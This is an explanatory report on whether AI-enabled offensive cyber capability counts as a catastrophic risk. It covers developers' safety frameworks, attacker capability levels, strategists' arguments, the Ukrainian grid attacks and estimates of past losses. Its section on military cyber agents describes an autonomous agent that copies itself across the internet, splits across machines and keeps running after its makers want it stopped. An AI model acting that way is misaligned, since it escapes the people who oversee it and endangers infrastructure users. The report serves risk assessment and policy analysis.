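# Does offensive cyber belong among catastrophic AI risks? The objections and the evidence

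## What counts as a catastrophic cyber risk, and the three objections

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to break into, steal from, disrupt or damage computer systems without permission. Developers of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their day) test their models for it, and government bodies run their own tests. Several developers include it, along with help with biological weapons, among the few abilities that might one day contribute to a catastrophe, but critics doubt that it belongs there.

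AI developers usually list catastrophic risks in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that names the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Halstead and Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) explain in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026) that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish such frameworks for catastrophic risks and follow them. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test for systemic risks and mitigate them. Safety frameworks cover only the most severe dangers, and a company's ordinary usage rules cover lesser misuse, such as producing abusive content, so whether cyberattacks count as catastrophic affects which rules and legal duties apply to them.

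### How an intrusion works

Suppose a criminal gang wants to extort money from a freight company with forty depots. The gang starts with reconnaissance, scanning the company's internet-facing machines, and finds a gateway through which employees log in from home. The gateway's software has a vulnerability, meaning a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. One member writes an exploit, which is code that uses one or more vulnerabilities to take control of a system or disrupt it. This exploit allows remote code execution, so the gang can run its own programs on the gateway from another country. Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it are separate jobs that call for different skills, which matters when assessing what an AI model can do.

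If the gateway's maker does not yet know about the flaw, the flaw is a zero-day, and there is no patch, which is a software update that fixes it. Makers usually take some time to write a patch after they learn of a flaw, and customers take more time to install it, so a publicly known flaw can stay useful to attackers for quite a while. Such a flaw is called an n-day, after the number of days the maker has known about it. The maker of the freight company's gateway issued a patch three weeks ago, but nobody at the company has installed it, so the gang needs no secret knowledge to break in.

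Control of the gateway gives the gang only a foothold. The gang uses a second exploit to gain an administrator's privileges, tries passwords it finds there on other machines, copies the customer records, and locates the dispatch server and the backups. It then runs its payload, the part of the malware that carries out the attacker's goal. Here the payload encrypts everything, and the gang demands a ransom. The whole sequence, from first reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal, is called the attack chain, and a failure at almost any link can stop it. A hardened system has up-to-date patches, separate zones and defenders who respond to intrusions. On such a system, the gateway flaw would be gone, the dispatch server would sit behind another barrier, and somebody might notice an administrator logging in at three in the morning.

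People carried out every step of that story. An AI model could have helped with one step by explaining the gateway flaw to a gang member who did not understand it. An agent is an AI model that plans and uses tools to take many actions with little or no human direction. In principle, the gang could give an agent the company's name and leave it to work through the chain.

An attack that uses a worm barely needs a chain. A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine, so the attacker does not have to break into each one separately. A data-damaging worm encrypts, wipes or corrupts data as it spreads. Halstead and Righetti argue that the hardest part of building one today is what they call an elite exploit, which needs no action by the victim, gives high-level remote control and works on more than ten million systems. Their risk model covers only data-damaging worms, and they note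 that espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure depend on a much broader set of skills.

### Five levels of attacker

Hackers range from teenagers to the intelligence services of large states, and an AI model that would transform the work of one might be useless to another. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, sorted cyber operations into five levels of operational capacity, according to the people, time, money and infrastructure behind them. Halstead and Righetti use the same levels to classify attackers by the most demanding operation each can carry out, and give a rough count of the attackers at each level.

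| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical attacker | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist | About 1 million |
| 2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hacker | 10,000–100,000 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal group, well-resourced terrorist organization | 100–1,000 |
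| 4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | North Korea, Iran | 10–50 |
| 5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | United States, China, Russia | About 5 |

The counts are rough and come from a small survey. They treat each state as a single attacker, however many hacking teams it runs. The levels also differ in more than money and headcount. Operations at the top two levels can draw on legal cover and the interception of communications, which clever code cannot provide.

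Still, the number of attackers at each level in the table explains much of the worry about AI. Uplift is how much better an attacker does with an AI model than without it. By these counts, there are about a hundred times as many attackers at level 2 as at level 3. If a model let even a fraction of the lone professionals do what now takes an experienced team of ten and a million dollars, the number of people able to mount such attacks would jump. The same model might give almost no uplift to the five states at the top, which already employ people with the necessary skills. The claim that AI "helps attackers" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which level it refers to.

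### How large a loss is catastrophic

A catastrophe threshold is the level of deaths or economic loss above which a law or framework counts an event as catastrophic. There is no agreed figure. Halstead and Righetti report that SB 53 sets its economic threshold at $1 billion, while OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion in damage. They leave open which figure is right, because a risk model can estimate how much harm a capability might do but cannot settle how much harm is acceptable.

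Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives no figure for how much harm counts as catastrophic. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary safety framework, defines "catastrophic risk" in a footnote as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company says it uses the words in their plain meaning and addresses statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate documents. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is more concrete, covering weapons that could cause events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19.

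Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya, a worm that Russia released in 2017, cost the world about $10 billion. A single cyberattack that costly would exceed the Californian figure tenfold but reach only a tenth of OpenAI's. It would hurt many companies but would not fundamentally destabilize global systems, so it probably would not count under the plain meaning of Anthropic's definition either. People who agree on every fact about such an attack can still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe if one is thinking of the statute and another of a pandemic.

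Economic loss is also only one effect of cyberattacks. Halstead and Righetti limit their estimates to costs such as lost revenue and repairs, because these are easier to quantify and depend less on classified information, and they list what this leaves out. In 2015, Chinese hackers took security clearance data on millions of Americans from the US Office of Personnel Management. Stuxnet, a worm that attacked Iranian nuclear centrifuges, did fairly limited economic damage but may have mattered a great deal geopolitically. The importance of either attack is hard to express in dollars, so anyone who wants to call such attacks catastrophic has to argue for it on other grounds.

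Ten thousand ransomware attacks that cost $1 million each also come to $10 billion, but this is diffuse harm, meaning damage spread over many separate victims and incidents without any single catastrophic event. Industry guidance does not distinguish sharply between the two. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that companies begin by identifying the most severe outcomes. Its examples include both destructive attacks on critical infrastructure and significant economic damage from data breaches. A destructive attack on a power grid would be a single event, while losses from data breaches mostly accumulate across many companies, though a single breach can be very expensive.

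### Which developers put cyber on the list

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts at least twelve developers that have published frontier safety frameworks. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and proposed such policies in 2023.) In their frameworks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all committed to mitigating catastrophic cyber risks. Halstead and Righetti single out Anthropic as the exception among leading developers, but its policy has changed, and its other documents suggest a different position.

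Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) set firm thresholds for helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automating AI research. Cyber operations was the only entry on a separate list of capabilities that needed "significant investigation". Anthropic described it as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for instance by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware or running large intrusions that are hard to detect. The company said that such capabilities could pose serious risks, and it promised to consult experts and test its models. It did not set a threshold because it did not yet know where one should be or what safeguards should follow.

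It also said stricter safeguards might turn out to be unnecessary because of "the potential use of similar capabilities for defensive purposes". A model that finds vulnerabilities can also help the people who patch them. For the weapons threshold, in the same document, Anthropic saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". So in 2024 Anthropic treated cyber and weapons differently at least partly because of what it believed about the balance between offense and defense. It did not give the size of the possible harm as the reason.

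The 2026 rewrite dropped the separate list. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has four thresholds: production of known chemical or biological weapons, production of novel ones, misaligned AI systems (systems that might pursue goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. None is for cyberattacks, so Halstead and Righetti's description holds for this version too. The policy discusses cybersecurity mostly as something Anthropic needs to prevent theft of its models.

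Anthropic gives no specific reason for omitting cyber from the policy. It says only that it wants to keep the policy focused on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most" and not to cover every obligation it faces. When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite in February, it explained that thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected, governments had moved slowly, and one company could not achieve the strongest safeguards alone. These are reasons to restructure the whole policy and do not explain why cyber in particular is missing.

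Two months later the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave access only to a small group of partners for defensive work. The model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety documentation published with the model, names those abilities as the main reason for the decision. According to a footnote, however, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic had assessed the model under that policy, going through the four listed thresholds, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The company therefore took its most drastic step over a model's release up to then outside the framework it had written for catastrophic risks.

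Other Anthropic documents do list cyber. Shortly before SB 53 came into force in January 2026, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. The framework covers cyber offense, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, AI sabotage and loss of control. In the same announcement, Anthropic summarized the federal transparency law it had proposed in 2025. That summary listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and misaligned autonomous models as serious risks, but did not mention cyber. Later in 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's set of proposals to governments, included cyber among four kinds of catastrophic risk that should justify a legal power to block a model's deployment. The company cited the thousands of severe vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found and the stakes for hospitals and the energy grid.

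Anthropic's documents therefore differ on whether cyber is a catastrophic risk. Perhaps the voluntary policy sets a much higher bar than the statute, and cyber clears only the statute's. That would fit the footnote about plain meaning, but it fits the policy proposal less well, since the proposal puts cyber next to biological weapons with no hint of a lower bar. Anthropic has not said that this is its reasoning.

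### The three objections

The case against treating cyber as a catastrophic risk has three parts, which rest on different facts.

**Diffuse and recoverable harm.** Most cyber harm is spread across many victims, who lose money or some days of work and then recover. A company can rebuild its computers and restore its data from backups, but deaths from a pandemic are permanent. The total cyber harm may be enormous and deserve a serious response from police, insurers and software makers, even if no single event comes near being a catastrophe.

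**Low marginal risk.** Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools, knowledge and services already allow. Skilled attackers already have exploits, ready-made malware and criminal services for hire, and the leading states have thousands of specialists. A model that makes these attackers somewhat faster changes little. Beginners benefit most, but they may still lack the infrastructure and patience for a serious attack.

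**Weak measurement.** Much of the evidence about AI and hacking comes from capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), puzzles in which a player exploits a planted weakness to retrieve a hidden string called the flag. Unlike an attacker facing a hardened system, the player knows that a weakness exists and that nobody is watching, so a high score may be weak evidence of the ability to attack a well-defended power grid.

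People who count cyber among catastrophic AI risks reply that past attacks stayed small partly because of limits that AI could remove. Skilled attackers were scarce, they worked at human speed, and each intrusion needed someone's attention. If AI agents can do the skilled work, an attacker could run many intrusions at once and finish them before defenders react. On this view, the historical record is a poor guide to the damage attacks could do once skilled attackers are no longer scarce.

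The objections can support the conclusion that developers and governments measure cyber risk badly, or the quite different conclusion that cyber should not be a catastrophic-risk domain at all. People often conflate the two, but weak measurement alone supports only the first. If puzzle scores are poor evidence about real attacks, they show neither that a high-scoring model is dangerous nor that a low-scoring one is safe. Halstead and Righetti make this point, citing a 2025 paper by Lukošiūtė and Swanda, and conclude that the field needs models of how a capability turns into harm. Biology has a similar problem. Anthropic says that its models now pass most of the quick biological tests, and that the tests therefore can no longer show the risk to be low but do not show it to be high either. The company still kept biology on its list.

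The objection that marginal risk is low applies more widely, but its force depends on the attacker and the baseline. It is strongest for states and weakest for the lone professionals at level 2, who are far more numerous. Its force can also change with each new model, so it better supports the judgment that a particular model adds little today than a permanent exclusion. The "existing tools" in the baseline also soon include other companies' AI models. In its current policy, Anthropic uses "marginal risk analysis" in this sense, to mean an argument that its own systems add relatively little risk given the AI systems others have already built. Each developer could truthfully make that argument in turn while the total risk kept rising. Anthropic commits to acknowledging significant absolute risk even where its own contribution is small.

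The remaining objection, that the harm is diffuse and recoverable, is the one that could take cyber off the list altogether. To do so, it has to hold for future attacks as well as past ones, and at a stated threshold. If NotPetya cost anything like $10 billion, the objection has already failed at a threshold of $1 billion. By Halstead and Righetti's estimates, no known attack comes close to $100 billion. At that threshold, the objection depends on whether something about computer networks, or about the people who attack them, keeps losses below that level.

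## Why strategists doubt that cyberattacks can be catastrophic

RUSI's *AI and Cyber* (2025), a commentary by Tom Johansmeyer for the British defense institute, traces warnings of a ruinous cyberattack to 1993, when two RAND analysts announced that cyberwar was coming. By 2012 the American defense secretary was warning of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack over the internet that would do the country grave damage. That attack has not come. Several scholars of war think there are reasons it hasn't, and if they are right, those reasons should apply to future attacks too.

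### War, coercion and temporary damage

The simplest argument is about the definition of war. *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (Rid, 2011) argued that cyber war had never happened, was not happening and was unlikely to happen. *The Myth of Cyberwar* (Gartzke, 2013) describes Rid's main point as being that cyberattacks are not violent or deadly enough to count as war.

That may be right, but something can be catastrophic without being a war, as a pandemic can. Lucas Kello, another scholar of international security, objected that a definition of war taken from Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist, hides the real danger. *Correspondence: A Cyber Disagreement* quotes him as writing that cyber weapons are "expanding the range of possible harms between the concepts of war and peace". Gartzke also thought the definition could become merely academic. It would hardly matter what anyone called cyberattacks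 if they could do what armies do, so he asked whether they could.

Gartzke starts from the premise that the ability to do harm is a poor guide to whether anyone will do it. Any driver waiting at a crossing could kill the pedestrians in front of the car, but almost none do, because they would gain nothing. He therefore looks at what an attacker could gain. States use force either to take something directly or to frighten an opponent into giving way, and he thinks cyberattacks are bad at both.

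Cyberattacks are a poor way to take things from another country because the damage does not last. An attacker might shut down a power grid or close airports at tremendous cost to the victim, but the victim will probably repair the damage quickly and be as strong as before. Gartzke imagines Japan attacking Pearl Harbor with "delay bombs" that disable ships for only hours or weeks. The raid would have enraged the United States without weakening it for long, and would have made sense only as the opening of an invasion. He concludes that a cyberattack is useful mainly to a state that can follow it with physical force. On this view, cyber weapons favor countries that are already strong, and the most exposed places are those already vulnerable to ordinary invasion.

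Threats fail for a different reason, which is that an attacker can't prove its ability without showing the target what to fix. If a state claims that it can switch off another country's military radios, the target will suspect a bluff, and only a demonstration would convince it. Gartzke calls such abilities "use and lose" capabilities and contrasts them with stealth aircraft, which the United States could reveal in the 1990s without making them much less effective, because other countries were slow to find countermeasures. Staying anonymous protects an attacker from retaliation but weakens its threats further, because the target can't surrender to an enemy it can't identify.

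These arguments assume that the attacker wants a lasting political gain, but a ransomware gang wants money, and some terrorists may want destruction for its own sake. Gartzke also treats the cost of a temporary shutdown as sunk. The victim can't recover the money whatever it does next, so the loss should not change its policy or the balance of power. But the full loss still counts toward a catastrophe threshold set in dollars. A week without electricity could cost far more than $1 billion without changing the balance of power.

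### The trilemma

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer of ETH Zürich looks at the mechanics of an operation instead of the attacker's motives. He compares hackers to spies who work their way into an institution and turn it against its owners. Both depend on secrecy, because a victim who discovers the intrusion can usually end it. Both also act through a system that somebody else designed and that they only partly understand.

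An attacker wants a cyberattack to have speed, intensity and control. Speed is how soon the effects appear after work begins. Intensity combines the severity of the effect on each target with the number of targets. Control covers both the attacker's hold on the system and the ability to get the intended result and no other. Maschmeyer argues that, other things being equal, a gain in one tends to mean a loss in the others. A hurried attacker studies the target less and makes more mistakes. An attacker who wants a bigger effect must get into more systems, or more sensitive ones, and each additional intrusion risks discovery. Careful control takes time and usually means fewer targets. Stuxnet, which combined a severe effect with fine control, took about five years to develop.

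He tests the idea on five operations against Ukraine that investigators attribute to Russian military intelligence or its fronts. He chose Ukraine because it should have been an easy target for the attackers, who shared much of the language and knew much of the industrial equipment.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | What the attackers failed to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2–3 months | Computers down for some hours | Staff restored the system from backups before the vote |
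| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without power, for up to six hours | Staff switched to manual control |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | One substation near Kyiv off for 75 minutes | The most destructive function did not work |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine | The worm spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets hit | Little, but the effect was small |

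The two attacks on Ukraine's power grid show the mechanism best. On May 12, 2014, the Russian hacking group Sandworm sent emails with an attachment to employees of Ukrainian energy companies. A recipient opened the attachment, which gave the hackers access to the office network, but they could not yet cut power from there. They needed about five months to get into the industrial control systems, the computers that run the physical equipment, and another fourteen to learn how to operate them.

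At 3:30 p.m. on December 23, 2015, the attackers used the power companies' own controls to disconnect about thirty substations in western Ukraine. They also flooded the companies' support lines with calls, and ninety minutes later they tried to wipe the affected computers to keep staff from restoring them. Employees switched to manual control and restored power within six hours. The blackout affected less than 1 percent of the population and about 0.015 percent of the country's daily energy consumption. The companies had a chance to prevent it. According to Maschmeyer, all of them had discovered the intrusion months earlier, but none had acted on it.

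A year later, at 11:53 p.m. on December 17, 2016, Sandworm launched a more ambitious attack near the capital. Its malware shut down a substation and cut 202.9 megawatts, enough for roughly 600,000 Ukrainian households at average consumption. The malware could in theory also have disabled protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment before a fault damages it. Dragos, an industrial security company, judged that a coordinated attack with such malware could have caused outages lasting a few days. But the hackers had not noticed that the control systems reversed the order of network addresses, so their commands to the relays went to meaningless addresses. The grid operator had learned from the 2015 attack and restored power by hand in an hour and a quarter.

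Maschmeyer argues that more intense attacks take longer to prepare, because the second attack took 31 months and the first took 19. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because he starts both counts in May 2014, so the 31 months include all the work on the first attack. Counted from the first blackout, the second attack took twelve months, so it was quicker than the first even though it was more ambitious. His evidence on control is better. In both cases the hackers got in and then misjudged what the equipment or its operators would do.

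The 2017 worms fit the theory more closely. Sandworm built NotPetya in six months by adapting existing malware and hiding it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread much further than the group seems to have expected and even hit Rosneft, a Russian state oil company. The United States responded with sanctions and later indicted six Russian officers. The group removed the automatic spreading from BadRabbit and made its encryption reversible. This took twice as long, and hardly anyone noticed the attack.

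Maschmeyer tested his theory on five operations by one country and scored them himself. That cannot establish a general law, and he calls for tests on a larger set of cases. *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (Jason Healey, 2022) objected that the assessment ignores several important factors. *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (Maschmeyer, 2022) replied that any operation that relies on secret exploitation faces the trade-off, and that such operations work less well the more urgent and important the goal.

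Maschmeyer's theory is more limited as a guide to catastrophe, because it explains why cyber operations seldom help a state reach its goals, not how much damage they can do. NotPetya was the most damaging of the five operations partly because its makers lost control of it. An attacker who does not care where the damage falls can give up control and keep speed and intensity. The trilemma makes large attacks hard to aim, but it does not limit the damage they do. Maschmeyer also exempts ransomware from the theory in a footnote because it matters little in competition between states, though it adds a good deal to total losses.

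### What keeps the damage down

In both Ukrainian blackouts, hackers controlled the computers, but people could still operate the equipment by hand. Manual operation can limit the harm regardless of the attacker's skill or motives, but it requires working equipment, manual controls, and enough staff who know how to use them. Maschmeyer notes that the plants in the 2015 attack dated from Soviet times, and newer systems may be harder to operate by hand. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, say that infrastructure often lacks manual overrides, because they cost money or because the owners trust their outer defenses. Manual fallback therefore varies from site to site, and owners can lose it by modernizing carelessly.

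Similarly, good backups make a loss of data temporary. Hackers attacked Ukraine's election commission four days before the presidential election of May 2014 and boasted of having destroyed its network, but the commission had backups and the vote went ahead. Backups help less if the attacker reaches them too, and they don't help with a damaged transformer, which has to be repaired or replaced. The failed part of the 2016 attack was therefore more worrying than the blackout itself.

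Deterrence restrains the most capable attackers. Jordan Schneider, who hosts the podcast and newsletter ChinaTalk, made the usual argument in a 2026 interview that the United States and China could attack each other's power plants and hospitals, but each would risk discovery and a very damaging response. His guest was Joshua Saxe, who worked as a contractor for American defense and intelligence agencies, founded the team at Meta that tests models for hacking ability, and recently co-founded a security company. Saxe answered that this holds in peacetime, but that countries at war use their weapons. He also pointed to groups such as Hezbollah, which might use AI to gain an ability they could never have built themselves. Deterrence is weaker against a group that is already fighting or has no power plants of its own to lose.

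### The comparison with a pandemic

Even people who want developers to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks have ranked the danger below others. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed six "tripwires", abilities that should trigger strong safeguards if a model gains them. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two cyber, and the others persuasion and the automation of AI research. Each had to create either a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion or a nontrivial chance of one costing more than $100 billion. Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

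One of Karnofsky's two cyber tripwires is a model that could raise a moderately resourced state's hacking program to the level of the best intelligence services, at least for work that hackers can do remotely. Such a state might then launch coordinated attacks on power and water plants or steal classified information on a large scale. The other is a model that dramatically speeds up finding valuable new vulnerabilities or writing exploits for them. Karnofsky thought software developers might be the main users of this ability, finding and patching flaws in advance, but he warned that a large enough number of exploits might overwhelm the people who write patches.

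He included both, but wrote in each case that the argument for very high damage was "probably not as strong" as for some of the other risks. He found the damage from the first hard to estimate, and gave the theft from the Office of Personnel Management as an example. For the second, he thought losses of tens of billions of dollars a year were plausible. But that is an annual total over many attacks, which this report defines as diffuse harm, and his criterion requires a single catastrophe. For biological weapons he could point to COVID-19, which cost trillions of dollars in lost output. Even without counting deaths, the pandemic cost at least a hundred times as much as NotPetya, which is usually estimated at about $10 billion.

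The gap comes from how pathogens and cyberattacks do harm. A pathogen spreads from person to person without further effort by whoever released it, and it kills some of the people it infects, whereas data destroyed in a cyberattack can be restored from a backup if there is one. Software patches are also easier to distribute than vaccines. Once a software maker has written a patch, it can send it to every customer at almost no cost, though many will be slow to install it. A vaccine has to be tested in trials, manufactured, and injected into each person.

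A worm resembles a pathogen in some ways. It spreads by itself, crosses borders, and can hurt the country that released it, as NotPetya did. It can also spread much faster than any disease, so a patch written after the outbreak begins comes too late for most victims. But a worm cannot kill directly. It can cause deaths only by disrupting something that depends on computers, such as a hospital or a heating system in winter, and the fallbacks already described may limit the harm. A worm that also wiped backups would come somewhat closer to a pathogen in the harm it could do, because victims would have nothing to restore.

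Cyberattacks might also contribute to other catastrophes. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, grants that cyber is not usually as directly disastrous as nuclear war or engineered pathogens, but adds that cyberattacks can in principle lead to disasters in almost every other domain. This is a good reason to protect laboratories and weapons systems with special care. It is a less convincing reason to give cyber its own category, because most of the harm would still come from the pathogen or the weapon.

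### Whether fleets of agents change the argument

The theories of Rid, Gartzke and Maschmeyer all predate AI agents. Johansmeyer, in the RUSI commentary, thinks AI is unlikely to alter the balance. He sees the fear of AI-driven attacks as a repeat of the fear of cyberwar, full of words like "could" and "may". The history of cyberattacks should make anyone cautious about new predictions of disaster. But those attacks relied on skilled people doing slow work, and he does not examine what happens if the people are no longer necessary.

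Saxe agrees with the skeptics that the cyber Pearl Harbor never arrived and that cyberweapons have disappointed the militaries that invested in them. He thinks one likely reason is that people had to carry out the attacks manually. He asks what would have happened if Russia had attacked the Ukrainian grid in a hundred places at once while its army was invading. Until recently, nobody had enough expert operators for that. If one person can supervise a large fleet of AI agents, the shortage might disappear. Saxe puts "substantial probability mass" on a future in which such attacks have strategic effects, though he says it is too early for firm claims.

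A hundred simultaneous copies of the 2015 blackout would leave about 23 million people without power, but if each lasted no more than six hours, the lost power would equal only about 1.5 percent of the country's energy consumption for one day. More simultaneous attacks would affect more people, but the blackout would not last longer unless local crews could not cope. During an invasion they might well not cope, and an advancing army might need only a few hours of blackout. Gartzke allowed for this case, in which physical force follows a cyberattack. Saxe's scenario therefore seriously challenges the claim that cyber operations are of minor importance in war, but it is a weaker challenge to the claim that cyberattacks alone do not cause catastrophes.

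A shortage of operators may not have been what limited the best programs. Saxe notes that small teams, perhaps dozens of people, have carried out very large operations, and he does not know how much more they would do with unlimited labor. He expects second- and third-tier states to gain more. In many programs, an official must also approve each target, and AI agents will not shorten that step unless governments let them choose targets themselves.

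AI seems to affect the three parts of Maschmeyer's trilemma unequally, with the clearest effect on speed. The attackers spent much of the nineteen months before the first blackout finding a way through the network and learning unfamiliar equipment, and models are good at reading manuals and code. Saxe says that two years ago models could complete perhaps half of the first step of an attack chain, and can now complete the whole of it, though not stealthily.

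Extra labor can also increase an attack's intensity, but only while the attacker stays hidden. Suppose agents break into a hundred power companies, and each company has a 5 percent chance of noticing and warning the others before the attack begins. The chance that none of them does is less than 1 percent. The attacker's real odds may be better, since the Ukrainian companies noticed and did nothing. Still, more labor does not remove the risk of detection, and defenders can also use agents to watch their networks, a job for which they have never had enough people.

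AI's effect on control is harder to judge. Maschmeyer expected that AI might help attackers map networks and direct large operations, but that it would also help defenders detect them, so the trilemma would probably remain. A model might well have caught the reversed addresses that spoiled the 2016 attack. Predicting how a whole grid and its operators will respond is harder, and probably requires practice on realistic equipment. Saxe imagines a government spending billions of dollars to train models on real or simulated infrastructure. He recalls that the makers of Stuxnet similarly tested their worm on actual centrifuges. Such training would improve control for a few rich states. On present evidence, AI eases the limit on speed the most and the limit on control the least, so it helps attackers who would accept indiscriminate damage like NotPetya's more than those who want precise results.

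Defenders get the same tools as attackers, and Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe ask how the balance changes as both sides invest more. In a toy example, attackers and defenders independently search a program with 100 discoverable flaws, and the defenders fix the ones they find. If each side finds 10, they will have one in common on average, which leaves the attackers with nine unfixed flaws. If each finds 50, the attackers have 25 on average, and if each finds 90, they have nine again. On these assumptions, equal investment helps the attackers at first and the defenders later.

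The example also assumes that a flaw is harmless once defenders have found it. On a machine that never receives the patches, attackers who find 90 flaws can use all 90. Saxe thinks AI has so far helped defenders more, because software makers can run the tools before they release a product and have fixed tens of thousands of vulnerabilities, while most attackers still rely on deceiving people and on publicly known flaws. But he also describes regional hospital networks whose security depends on one or two IT employees. Lohn examined nine common arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and concluded that AI would strengthen some and weaken others, with no overall answer. Large technology companies may become safer while hospitals and small utilities become easier targets.

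Dubber and Lazar make the most direct case for catastrophe, focusing on fully autonomous agents that a military builds to plan and carry out cyberattacks. They set a high bar, adopting a scale of catastrophe on which the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami ranks near the bottom. They go through the seven steps of a standard model of the attack chain and cite AI tools for each. They concede that the weakest link is the last step, in which the agent decides by itself how and when to do the damage. They argue that states will aim such agents at electricity, water and fuel because threatening these gives them leverage over rivals. Small states might even want a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates automatically after a defeat.

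This conflicts with Gartzke's point about threats. A dead hand deters only those who believe in it, but a state that proves it can break into a rival's grid also shows the rival what to repair. Disclosing an exploit destroys its value, which is also why Dubber and Lazar say arms control would fail. States might still build such weapons out of overconfidence or for use in war, but deterrence is a weak reason to expect them to.

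Their argument about loss of control is stronger. A tank stops when it runs out of fuel, but an agent that copies itself across the internet could keep running after its makers wanted it to stop. It could split itself across many machines and replace any that defenders removed. Dubber and Lazar admit that a model split this way would run slowly and might be easier to notice, but they regard these as engineering problems. Such an agent would undermine two of the limits on harm. Nobody can deter software that no longer has a government behind it, and restoring a computer from backup achieves little if the agent breaks in again the next day.

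People could still run systems by hand, and Dubber and Lazar recommend more manual fallback, along with paper records and other backups that no hacker can reach. They do not estimate how many people a runaway agent would kill or what the damage would cost. In their worked example, an agent wipes a country's electoral rolls eight days before a vote. That would be a grave attack on a democracy, but it would not do harm on the scale of a tsunami. To do that much harm, the agent would have to keep power or water off for longer than people could manage by hand, and Dubber and Lazar do not show how it would do so.

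## Losses and deaths from past cyberattacks

Tom Johansmeyer, who wrote the RUSI commentary, has also estimated the losses from past cyber events. *Rewriting History* (2026) lists 24 events since 1998 that each hit a significant number of victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. Together they cost about $356 billion. He excludes losses that fell on a single company, however large, such as the breach at the credit agency Equifax, an example he gave in War on the Rocks. He includes the 2024 outage in which the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed its customers' computers, although no attacker was involved.

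Johansmeyer found most of his figures by searching the internet. He collected 93 estimates from 20 sources, many of them popular articles about the most expensive viruses in history, and used his judgment where they disagreed. For SoBig, a 2003 email worm, some sources gave about $30 billion and others about $37 billion. He took the higher figure, which is $73 billion in 2025 dollars, because it matched an estimate from the computer security firm mi2g. For Chernobyl, a 1998 virus, his only source gave a range from $250 million to "Several Billion", and he chose $1 billion, which he called "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

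Events up to 2004 account for 82 percent of the total. Halstead and Righetti trace many of the largest estimates for those years to mi2g, which never published its method. Critics accused the firm of inflating its estimates to attract customers. Its figures imply that yearly damage from major attacks rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003. A Computer Security Institute and FBI survey of hundreds of American IT professionals showed only a 1.6-fold rise over the same years. If Johansmeyer's figure for 1999 is right and losses then grew at the survey's rate, major attacks cost about $4 billion in 2003, not $120 billion.

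Estimates for single worms are no more consistent. At a congressional hearing in November 2003, estimates of SoBig's cost ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. The creator of the 1999 worm Melissa admitted in a plea agreement to causing more than $80 million in damage. Johansmeyer treats that figure as an outlier and uses $1.3 billion. A plea agreement may state only a minimum, but the larger figure is sixteen times as high and has no published calculation to support it. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the estimates from before 2005 were at least ten times too high.

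These errors don't undermine Johansmeyer's main conclusion that economies can absorb the cost of large cyberattacks. He has said that he tends to choose the higher estimate to show that even high estimates are modest, so lower figures would strengthen his case. But the errors do matter for his conclusion that losses have fallen steeply since the early 2000s. By his figures, large events cost an average of about $42 billion a year from 1998 to 2004 and about $3 billion a year from 2005 to 2024. If the early figures are ten times too high, the average for 1998 to 2004 is only about $4 billion, and most of the decline disappears.

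He also compares cyber losses with natural disasters, which cost about $320 billion in 2024. The worst year on his list, 2003, totals a little over $130 billion, even with the doubtful estimates included. But the disaster figure combines many storms, floods and earthquakes around the world, so economies' ability to absorb it is weak evidence that they could absorb a single cyberattack of the same size.

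### Yearly losses and the largest events

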